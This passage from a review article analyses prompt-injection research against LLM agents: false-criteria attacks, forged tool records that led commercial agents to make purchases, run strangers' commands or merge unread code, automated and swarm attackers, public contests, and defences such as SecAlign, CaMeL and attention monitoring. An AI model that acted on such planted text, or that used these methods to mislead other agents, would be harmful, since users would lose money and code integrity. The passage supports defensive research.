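| Two random rules, with justification | 68.5 / 42.1 / 89.7 | 70.7 / 75.5 / 89.9 |
| Two failed rules, no justification | 61.6 / 35.3 / 59.2 | 54.8 / 58.2 / 45.5 |

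Removing the justification weakened the attack by 28 to 51 points. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the models usually write out criteria before giving a verdict, and the added passage looks as if that step is already done.

The paper describes using one rule as modestly weaker than using two, but on reviews with Qwen3-4B one rule did better by 13 points. It also reports a substantial drop for random rules on every task, but on spam the drop was only three points with Qwen3-4B and six with Gemma. Perhaps most spam fails a randomly chosen rule anyway.

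Gemma's published replies suggest that it treated the false rule as part of its task. It described one comment as highly offensive, then classified it as outside the stated definition of toxicity. When the added text only ordered it to answer "non-toxic", Gemma mentioned the order and refused. A user might well supply an unusual definition of toxicity, so only the position of the text shows that this one came from somebody else.

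The full justification ends by stating the wrong label, which comes close to the direct order that the paper's definition rules out. It also imitates a model's reasoning, including the markers, much like the forged thoughts in the previous section. An appendix therefore reports results for a version without the markers or the stated conclusion, which still succeeded in 92.3% of cases on the spam task with Gemma. That version still states that the message fails the rule, so the model needs only one short inference to reach the wrong label.

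In the same appendix, about 200 tokens of meaningless filler changed 30.7% of Gemma's correct spam verdicts, and twice as much filler changed 30.1%. Liu and colleagues treat this as a low baseline, but it means many of the verdicts were already fragile. The two rules without a justification changed 45.5%, only about 15 points more than the filler. It would help to know how many verdicts change when the model judges the same message again with nothing added.

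Tasks on which the victims were more accurate also tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.616 across the 15 combinations of victim and task (p = 0.014). The authors suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on shortcuts, which a false rule can replace. Models that follow written criteria closely might also be both more accurate and easier to mislead, and the correlation can't separate these explanations. The 15 points share models and tasks, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

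### StruQ and SecAlign

Warnings in the prompt did little against Criteria Attack. On film reviews with Gemma, telling the model to expect malicious text cut the success rate of one goal-hijacking attack from 100% to 1.6%, while Criteria Attack's rate went from 93.9% to 94.4%.

Liu and colleagues also tested two defences that retrain the model. The first comes from *StruQ* (2024). Its software puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate parts of a structured query, and its training teaches the model to follow only the instruction part. The second comes from *SecAlign* (2024). According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign keeps the separators and the filter that strips imitations of them from the data, but trains the model on preferences. Each training example contains an injected instruction and two replies: y⁺ follows the trusted instruction and y⁻ follows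 the injected one. The standard loss for this kind of training, called direct preference optimisation, is

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β controls how far π may differ from π₀. Minimising the loss makes the obedient reply more likely relative to the hijacked one. JailAgent's ranker uses a loss of the same form.

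The two replies in such a pair differ in whose instruction they follow. Under Criteria Attack, "spam" and "not spam" both answer the user's question, so the training does not directly teach the model to prefer the correct one.

The next table gives success rates in percent for Criteria Attack and two goal-hijacking attacks. Topic Attack leads the model through an invented conversation towards the attacker's instruction. Combined Attack fakes a completed answer and then tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

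| Attack | StruQ: toxic / reviews / spam | SecAlign: toxic / reviews / spam |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria Attack | 47.3 / 56.1 / 58.9 | 15.2 / 22.8 / 55.3 |
| Topic Attack | 12.3 / 7.2 / 39.6 | 15.4 / 3.4 / 84.8 |
| Combined Attack | 18.1 / 11.0 / 16.5 | 2.1 / 0.8 / 12.2 |

Criteria Attack was clearly the strongest against StruQ. Against SecAlign, Topic Attack beat it on two of the three tasks, by 84.8% to 55.3% on spam and narrowly on toxic comments. Averaged over all three, Topic Attack scored about 35% and Criteria Attack about 31%. The paper's remark that Criteria Attack often reaches around 50% against these defences fits StruQ much better than SecAlign, where it did so only on spam. The paper reports no filler control for the retrained models, so some of the spam figure may again reflect fragile verdicts.

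Topic Attack reached its 84.8% by hijacking the goal, which the defence was designed to prevent. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) had already found such weaknesses. Earlier tests had scored GCG's success, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign. Its re-test used more varied tasks and found scores above 0.80 against StruQ on two benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one. Criteria Attack exposes a gap that follows from how these defences define an attack, but closing it would still leave them open to ordinary goal hijacking.

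### Obeying every instruction but one

Liu and colleagues checked whether a hijacked model was still following its instructions by giving Gemma a harmless side task along with the spam task. In separate tests, the model had to add a greeting and a farewell, report details about the sender, answer with a number instead of a word, or reply in a fixed data format.

Under Criteria Attack, Gemma carried out three of these side tasks 98% of the time. It reported the sender's details 76% of the time, compared with 69% without an attack. Under the six rival attacks, compliance was at most 49% on every side task, and under two of them Gemma never reported the sender's details.

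The paper says this "quantitatively proves" that the model kept the user's intent. That is too strong, since a model can keep to a format without understanding what the user wants from the spam filter. The result better supports a practical conclusion about detection. If a developer added a side task, such as a greeting, and treated its absence as a sign of hijacking, this check would catch many goal hijacks but almost no Criteria Attacks.

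All of this evidence comes from models that label one item at a time. The first version of Liu and colleagues' paper, posted in January 2026, referred to subverting "LLM classification" in its title, which describes the experiments more accurately than the final title's "reasoning alignment". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no multi-step agent and that their results may not carry over to one. In an agent, a wrong verdict could lead straight to a harmful action, or the next tool result could expose the mistake.

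*Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested something closer to an agent's choice of action, with more reassuring results. Its target was Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions and writes no free text. The attacker tries to make one of the listed actions more likely without changing the user's task or the list. Familiar injection techniques shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely changed the chosen action. The study didn't test Criteria Attack's false rules, so it doesn't show whether those would have worked better.

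### Attention as a warning sign

If the output looks normal, a defender might look inside the model. Language models contain many attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier tokens as the model processes a new one. *Attention Tracker* (2024) selects a set H of heads that respond strongly to injections and averages the attention they pay to the instruction I:

FS = (1 / |H|) × Σ Aₕ(I), summed over the heads h in H

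The result is called the focus score. A low score suggests that something in the data has drawn the model away from its instruction.

Liu and colleagues found that Criteria Attack lowered the focus score on all three tasks, though by less than goal hijacking did. They say clean and attacked inputs can still be told apart, and they recommend monitoring attention. But they show only score distributions, with no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any threshold, so a developer can't yet tell how useful the detector would be.

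Length could also explain the drop. Criteria Attack adds about 200 tokens, and because an attention head's weights add up to 1, any extra text can take attention from the instruction. The natural comparison is harmless text of the same length, which the published scores don't include.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) raises two further objections. The method needs labelled attacks to choose its attention heads, although its inventors described it as needing no training. It also assumes that an attack always moves attention away from the instruction. A false criterion might not reliably move attention away, because it concerns the same subject as the instruction. The original tests covered five open models with at most nine billion parameters. Developers who rent a model through a commercial service usually can't read its attention weights.

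### Disguising text as trusted data

Attention to the instruction would be an even less direct test for an attack on the facts. One such attack, which Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, exploits the way tools package their results. When the mailbox assistant fetches an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body. Both arrive in one structured record, in which punctuation marks where each field begins and ends.

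An attacker can write an email body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another from the user's manager. Ordinary software applies the format's exact rules and finds one email, but the model infers the structure from how the text looks and may treat it as two. If it does, and the user has asked the assistant to act on the manager's messages, the assistant will act on the forged one as part of that request.

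Let I be the instructions, T the data a tool vouches for, U the data that strangers can write and A the attacker's addition to U. The attack succeeds when

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

so that the model responds almost as if the trusted tool had supplied A. In ordinary injection, the model responds as if A were part of I. Inventing experience on a CV would be a different attack again, because the screening model would still know that the applicant wrote it.

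Older attacks on databases and web pages also insert punctuation, but they have to match the format exactly. Choi and colleagues found that attacks on a model don't need an exact match. They tested six commercial models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote a comment. The models returned the attacker's false data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases with lists of web page elements.

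With GPT-5.2 and JSON, several kinds of incorrect punctuation worked about as well as the default, succeeding 35.8% to 43.3% of the time. On web pages, they cut success from 100% to between 20% and 53.3%. Forged fragments that didn't form a whole record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. The web rates without a defence are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so the 100% may represent as few as 15 cases.

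### What happened in each product

Choi and colleagues then attacked products already in use. The attacker could post a review, a comment or a proposed code change but couldn't alter the agent or the user's request.

| User's request | Products | Forged information | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the reviews on a shop page | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The identifier of a page button | Clicked a purchase button while trying to read more reviews |
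| Apply the maintainer's fix from a GitHub discussion | Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI | The author and role on a comment | Ran a stranger's command on the developer's computer |
| Review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A record of a check that never took place | Merged code it had not read |

Browser agents give the model a simplified list of the page's elements, each with an identifier, and keep a private map from the identifiers to the real buttons. The attacker's review contained a fake list entry for a "read more" button with the purchase button's identifier. When the model chose the fake entry, the software looked up the identifier in the unaltered map and clicked the real purchase button. The attacker could predict the identifier because all three products numbered elements in order. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser,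 resisted the attack because it used random identifiers.

The attack on code review goes furthest because it forges the agent's history. The description of the proposed change contained a fake tool call and result, which showed a harmless edit. The agent concluded that it had already inspected the code, so it approved the change, which actually contained malicious code.

Assistants with access to messages made similar mistakes. ChatGPT and Claude attributed an email to a sender the attacker had invented, and Claude Code attributed a Slack message to the channel's administrator.

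Each attacker had to know how the product formats its data. For software that runs on the user's machine, the researchers could read the code, watch the output or reverse-engineer the program. When a format existed only on the vendor's servers, they had to get the model to reveal it. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort, and that a company's smaller models often share a format with its larger ones and are easier to break.

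The paper gives no success rates for the product attacks. It shows that each attack can work, but the agent might resist it on another run. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agent runs up to the point where the agent read an injection, then let it continue many times. When agents reasoned at length, a rerun had a different outcome up to 35% of the time. They tested ordinary injections on a different model, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason not to rank these products by whether one demonstration worked. The case for Atlas's defence is stronger because the researchers also tested the mechanism behind it separately.

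### What approval prompts stopped

Several of these products prompted the user before acting. Claude in Chrome showed a permission prompt before clicking, but the prompt didn't identify the element or give a reason for the click, so a user who expected the agent to open more reviews had no way to spot the purchase.

By default, the coding agents asked before running any command, so the attack needed the user's approval to finish. Claude Code's prompt showed the actual command, and a careful developer could have looked up the package. But the accompanying description repeated the false belief the attacker had planted, that the maintainer had suggested the package. The prompt for the merge identified the proposed change but didn't show its contents.

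Choi and colleagues conclude that users would probably approve. That is plausible, but they did not test it with users, so nobody knows how many would have stopped to check. A developer could have found the malicious code by opening the proposed change outside the agent, but that would have meant doing the review that the agent was supposed to do.

The team reported the problems before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. In July 2026 Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." The Hacker News also wrote that there were no public reports of the attack being used outside research.

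### Looking for a changed goal

In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues added 108 data-injection attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. Without an added defence, 49.1% succeeded. The benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

Part of that gap may come from novelty. The data injections were new, whereas AgentDojo's instruction injections had been public since 2024, and model developers have had time to train against them. NIST's red-teamers also did far better once they wrote new attacks for their target model. A fairer comparison would include instruction injections newly adapted to GPT-5.2. An attack in this experiment could also succeed by putting a false value in the final answer, which a model has less reason to refuse than an order to send money.

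The table shows how the data injections fared against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected commands in the input | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7 |
| Random tags | Adds unpredictable labels to field names | 28.7 |
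| CaMeL, no policy | Gives untrusted text to a second model that can't call tools | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1 |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with written policies | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between data | 0 |

Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks, though it caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through and referred 14 to a person. It gave the correct reason for only one referral, so a reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem. From the agent's side, clicking for more reviews was a sensible way to write the review summary the user had requested.

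A check could still catch that attack by looking up what the button does, since a request for a summary doesn't call for a purchase. The forged maintainer is harder to catch because the user did ask the agent to run the maintainer's fix, so the check would have to confirm the author with GitHub. Criteria Attack leaves even less to look up, because a checker would need its own definition of spam. The false rule might also mislead a checker that is another language model reading the same message.

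The defences that did better have drawbacks or unresolved problems. CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. The normal version had a bug that lost track of where some data came from, so its 23.1% result may understate what the design can do.

Random tags kept ordinary performance at 83.3%. They failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up every transaction, because a false entry could count towards the total without the right tag. In the simpler question tests, the tags cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less. It stayed that low even when the attacker guessed the tag correctly, so secrecy can't explain the protection there. The researchers had also told the model to trust only tagged fields, and that instruction may explain much of it. On web pages, where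 the defence replaced the identifiers with random ones, a correct guess raised the attack's success rate back to between 60% and 100%.

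## Comparisons across models and attack types

Most of the researchers discussed so far tested their own attack on a few models. Researchers need to run the same attacks on many agents to find out whether reasoning generally makes agents easier or harder to redirect.

InjecAgent, released by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues in 2024, was an early attempt at such comparisons. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites its finding that GPT-4, in the ReAct format, followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases. Every case used the same style of wording. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks of this kind no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025. InjecAgent still provides test cases for newer attacks, as in the UDora experiments.

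### TRAP's cloned websites

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* to be closer to real browsing. They used working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, and planted the attack text only where an ordinary user could write, such as in a review or an event's location field. The agents had 18 everyday tasks, such as finding a new deadline in an email.

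The researchers combined each task with 35 versions of the planted text. Each version paired one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or social proof, with one of five ways of manipulating a model: fake reasoning steps, a gibberish suffix, worked examples, role-play, or an order to ignore earlier instructions. This made 630 runs per model.

Korgul and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link to an outside site, because the attacker controls everything the agent reads after the click. A click is also easy to score, whereas if an agent starts a long malicious task and stops, it is hard to tell whether it refused or got stuck. But Illendula and colleagues set a much higher bar by requiring a completed attack, and an agent that clicks might still leave the hostile page without doing any harm.

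| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack (%) | Runs in which the agent clicked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 43 |

Llama 4 Maverick's low rate probably doesn't reflect good judgement, since it completed only four of the 18 ordinary tasks and may often have lost track of the task before the planted text could mislead it. Across all six models, 639 of the 3,780 runs hit the 35-step limit after the agent had encountered the planted text, so these agents were disrupted even if they never clicked.

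The paper reports each manipulation method's share of all successful attacks. These shares can be converted into success rates because every method appeared in the same number of runs. Imitation reasoning steps worked in 30% of runs, twice the 15% for an order to ignore earlier instructions, but they were one of several methods that worked about equally well. Worked examples also succeeded in 30% of runs, and the gibberish suffix succeeded in 31%, even though nobody had optimised it for any model.

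Imitation reasoning can account for at most 46% of DeepSeek-R1's failures, because each model was tested with that method in only 126 runs and DeepSeek-R1 failed by clicking in 273 runs overall. Korgul and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that its failures came almost entirely from imitation reasoning.

Small changes to the page affected success rates more than most differences between models did. In a controlled comparison on one email task, attacks using buttons succeeded 46% of the time on two models and 66% on a third, while attacks using links succeeded 6% to 9% of the time. Rewording the text to mention the user's task raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The paper calls these the two most vulnerable tasks, but that claim is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 25%.

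Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. This asymmetry follows from the models' different totals. Every model faced the same 630 cases, and attacks succeeded in 80 cases on GPT-5, 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 on both. The overlap is about twice the 35 shared successes expected by chance. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker should develop attacks on the strongest agent, but the difference between the two percentages only reflects how many attacks worked on each model.

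### What the published traces show

Korgul and colleagues published excerpts of agents' reasoning from just before they clicked or moved on. In the clearest case of resistance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative restaurant reviews when it found several identical ones that seemed designed to send it to another site. It described them as suspicious, finished as much of the task as it could and told the user. In a related run, the planted text was disguised as an administrator's notice. The same model reasoned that the notice was blocking the reviews and that it had to accept the terms to read them.

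DeepSeek-R1 reasoned similarly while looking for a deadline in an email. The planted text claimed that a click was necessary to view the content, and the model concluded that clicking would reveal the deadline. In both hijacked runs, the agent was still trying to do the user's task but had a false belief about what the task required, much like the agents that Choi and colleagues misled with forged data.

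In one run, GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times and then clicked, with no visible reasoning. Korgul and colleagues suggest that the planted text's request for brief narration may have suppressed the reasoning. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 reasoned but the log didn't show it, since developers of leading models typically don't show users the raw reasoning (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In another run, GPT-5 scrolled past a planted notice and completed its search without mentioning it. Until the click, the visible text didn't distinguish the run that complied from the one that resisted.

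In two runs with an identical set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned in opposite ways. In one it decided to click the link because the page told it to, and in the other it dismissed the link as a distraction. Reading only one of these traces could therefore mislead us about how the model handles injections. The overall rates are steadier than the individual runs, differing by less than three percentage points across three repeats of 120 cases. The selected traces come without counts, so we can't tell how common each pattern is.

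### Whether the agent reaches the text

An attack can also fail because the agent never reads it. Rashidi tested this in May 2026 with 20 office tasks, each built around a sequence of three tool calls. The test moved the planted instruction from the first tool result to the fifth. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's email address, or an equivalent target, appeared in a call that took some action. The table shows the outcomes for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

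| Position of the text | Attack succeeded | Agent read it but didn't comply | Agent stopped before reaching it | Success among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

The main result is that the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero at later positions, mostly because agents answered before reaching the attack text. Among runs that reached the text, the success rate was about the same at the first position (67%) as at the second (57%), and the later groups are too small to show a trend. No task needed a fourth or fifth call, so only agents that made unnecessary calls reached those positions. The count of runs that reached the text is approximate, because Rashidi infers it from the number of tool calls, and in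 one run the agent called the third tool first.

Rashidi concludes from an experiment with 20 runs at each position that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of its successful attacks. This defense would not hinder an attacker who controls a later source or learns that the first is being cleaned.

The same tasks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. When the text was in the first tool result, Haiku answered without calling any tool in nine of the 20 runs, so it never saw the text. It didn't comply in the other 11, but zero successes in 11 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25%.

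Rashidi also varied the wording while keeping the text in the first position. A plain request succeeded in five of 20 runs, an appeal to the user's benefit in 11, a claim of authority in 12 and an instruction to take on a new role in 15. Rashidi states in the abstract that this range isn't statistically significant, but compared each wording only with the claim of authority. The same test gives p ≈ 0.004 for the widest gap, 15 against five, a difference that would stay significant after correcting for the six possible pairs.

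Limiting the agent to three, five or seven turns made almost no difference, with success rates of 60%, 60% and 65% at the first position. One diagram in the paper gives 10% for three turns, which contradicts its table and text. Most runs ended before the limit mattered, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that work through dozens of steps.

### Attackers that search automatically

Rashidi used the same planted text against every target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the June 2026 comparison of GCG and TAP, lets the attack adapt. It uses 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo, and counts a success only if the attacker's action took place, for instance if the email was sent.

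On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in about 45% of runs and GCG in about 24%. In a further test on two of the four domains, choosing GCG's replacement tokens at random worked at least as well as using the gradient (about 33% success versus 25%). This raises doubts about how much white-box access helps an attacker in this kind of search.

GPT-5, running at a medium reasoning setting, was much harder to redirect. TAP succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs. The version of TAP that looks for one text to use on many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in four independent attempts on 30% of the combinations. The result also depended heavily on the attacking model. This version's success rate per run fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker.

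Texts that falsely claimed authority often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed against GPT-5. The texts that did work against GPT-5 made use of the task the user had already given it.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the search in November 2026. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams of two, share notes and their best attempts, and can together query the target up to 320 times per scenario. They try to get the target to make one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutoring session. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger.

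The next table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the swarm succeeded at least once. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, was the attacker throughout. Every target ran at a high reasoning setting, and the Gemini models ran without the filters and other defences Google normally adds.

| Target | Success within 150 queries (%) | Success within the full budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
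| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as the attacker instead, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. A developer who tested only with that attacker might have reported a perfect robustness score for Argon.

Attackers can achieve higher success rates than those in the table, which come from runs with a fixed collection of strategies. When Kurakin and colleagues started with an empty collection and let the attackers add each success to it for use in later scenarios, the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries rose from 66% to 95%.

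These rates come from attacks with harmless goals, so they are hard to apply to theft or sabotage, which a model has more reason to refuse. Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful act, but they tested only single calls.

### Public competitions

People can also search for attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025 on agents running 22 models. Participants could plant text in an agent's data or argue with the agent in chat, so the contest covered two different threat models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports another contest, based on AgentDojo, in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. This test was stricter than the one used for the paper's automated attacks.

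The contest that NIST helped to analyse, described by Dziemian and colleagues, covered only planted text. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide the attack from the user in its final answer.

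The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include all attempts, even the roughly three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging. They can't be compared with Kurakin and colleagues' results, in which a scenario counts as compromised after one success in hundreds of attempts. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is a closer equivalent, at 35% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

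Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. This small lead may not be reliable, because a language model did much of the sorting, each attempt had about four labels, and one persistent participant could shift a strategy's average. Dziemian and colleagues also switched reasoning off on ten of the 13 models, so the result shows that forged reasoning can work on models that aren't producing their own, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that reason at length.

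Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Attacks from these contests have become much less effective. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which fewer than 1% of transferred attacks succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The swarm's 34% against Gemini 4 Argon shows that such a score can be a poor predictor of how well a model resists new attacks written for it, although the two tests also had different goals and allowed very different numbers of attempts.

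### Does more reasoning make agents harder to redirect?

A longer reasoning trace gives an agent more chances to notice that an instruction came from the wrong place, but also more chances to find a reason to follow it. *AdapTools* (2026) designs its attack around the first effect. It assumes that a reasoning agent will readily flag a tool call unrelated to its task, so it looks for calls that fit the task.

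The best test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Two studies come close to this, and in both the reasoning version was slightly more resistant to attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Models compared | Attacks | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 2,449 successful attacks from the Gray Swan contest | 35 | 30 |
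| Qwen3-235B and its Thinking version | GCG strings, each optimised on Qwen3-4B for one task | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B and its Thinking version | GCG strings optimised on Qwen3-4B for many tasks | 29.6 | 22.3 |

Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack once per model. The contest attacks may skew the comparison between the two versions of Kimi in both directions. The collection includes attacks that participants had already used successfully on the Thinking version, which inflates its attack success rate. Most of the others were written for models with reasoning switched off, and may have failed on the Thinking version only for that reason.

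The Qwen comparison in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* uses 20 task combinations, with four strings per combination and six attempts per string. The totals therefore look large, but a few tasks could produce the whole difference. The strings were fixed before they were tested on either large model.

Both studies also compare separately named versions of models, which may have had different training. A developer who trains a model to reason may also improve its resistance to injection, and the difference in resistance would then have little to do with its reasoning during the attack. Dziemian and colleagues planned to test every model with and without reasoning in their next contest, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

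Extended reasoning seems to reduce attack success by at most three to seven points when the attacker doesn't adapt. Differences between models that all reason are far larger. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded within 150 queries in 13% to 99% of scenarios, depending on the target, even though the targets all used the same high reasoning setting. In TRAP, GPT-5 has the lowest attack success rate and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, and both are reasoning models. Only three models in the contest had reasoning on, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a rate of 1.3%. Training probably explains much more of this variation than the amount of reasoning does.

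Most of the evidence that reasoning is a weakness comes from tests of particular ways to exploit it. Nakash and colleagues tested attacks that used forged thoughts, and Ye and colleagues tested attacks that used imitation reasoning. Both made agents comply more often. Neither experiment compared longer reasoning with shorter, so they show that an attacker can use the reasoning trace, but not that an agent would be safer without one.

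Kurakin and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could read the target's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 150 queries, seeing the reasoning trace raised the success rate from zero to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon and from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate rose by only two points against each of the two older Gemini models. Attackers can presumably see in the trace what made the target suspicious and remove it from the next attempt. A developer can prevent this by hiding the trace from outsiders, though someone with their own copy of an open model could still read it.

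Attacks that beat strong reasoning models tend to connect the unwanted action to the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unwanted call look like a step the task depended on. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 in the June comparison also used the user's task, and DeepSeek-R1 clicked in TRAP because it inferred that the click would reveal the email. Perhaps reasoning helps agents reject crude commands but leaves them exposed to text that gives them a plausible reason to act. That would explain why reasoning helps a little against recycled attacks and doesn't stop adaptive ones, but none of these studies tested this by running the adaptive attacks with reasoning switched off.

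Safeguards outside the model also make comparisons harder. Kurakin and colleagues ran a version of their attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's usual defences in place, and it succeeded in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In their own tests without those defences, the attack succeeded in 97 of 100. But the AgentDojo test also allowed 25 queries instead of 150, relied on GLM-5.3 as the attacker and used scenarios with openly malicious goals. Any of these differences could have lowered the success rate, so the drop may have nothing to do with the target's reasoning.

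## Using red-team results to harden agents

Developers can also turn successful attacks into training data, so that the next version of the agent learns to ignore similar ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of attacking and retraining purple-teaming, because security teams call attackers red and defenders blue. An automated attacker attacks the agent, and the developer keeps every text that hijacks it, then trains the agent on tasks containing those texts.

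He and colleagues used two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the agent does on a clean version of a task and trains it to do the same when the planted text is present. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts the attacked task itself and earns the reward

R = U × (1 − H)

where U is 1 if it finishes the user's task and H is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Refusing to act earns nothing, because U is then 0.

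### How the automated attackers learn

The main experiment compared two published attackers that also learn by RL. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, introduced RL-Hammer, and Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, introduced the attacker of that name. In both, a language model writes a group of candidate texts, and software tries each one on the target. A candidate scores r = 1 if the target does what the attacker wants and r = 0 otherwise. Training then makes candidates more or less likely according to their advantage:

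advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one candidate in ten succeeds, its advantage is (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3, and each failure gets −0.33. If all ten fail, as is common with well-defended targets, the attacker has nothing to learn from. Wen and colleagues therefore train the attacker against an easy model and a hard one together. Yin and colleagues give extra weight to rare successes and encourage varied output until successes become common.

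RL-Hammer and PISmith both far outperform prewritten attacks. On 100 InjecAgent cases, RL-Hammer hijacked GPT-4o 98% of the time and GPT-5 72% of the time, while the prewritten attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. PISmith hijacked GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts on AgentDojo, and in 52% after Yin and colleagues added training tasks from a second benchmark.

Once a trained attacker finds a technique that works, it has little incentive to find another. Wen and colleagues noticed that RL-Hammer often settled on the same opening and closing sentences for every goal, so anyone could reuse those sentences without the trained attacker. A large number of successful attacks may therefore be variations of a single one.

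### A larger collection and a weaker agent

He et al. ran both attackers on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn also contains helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it reads.

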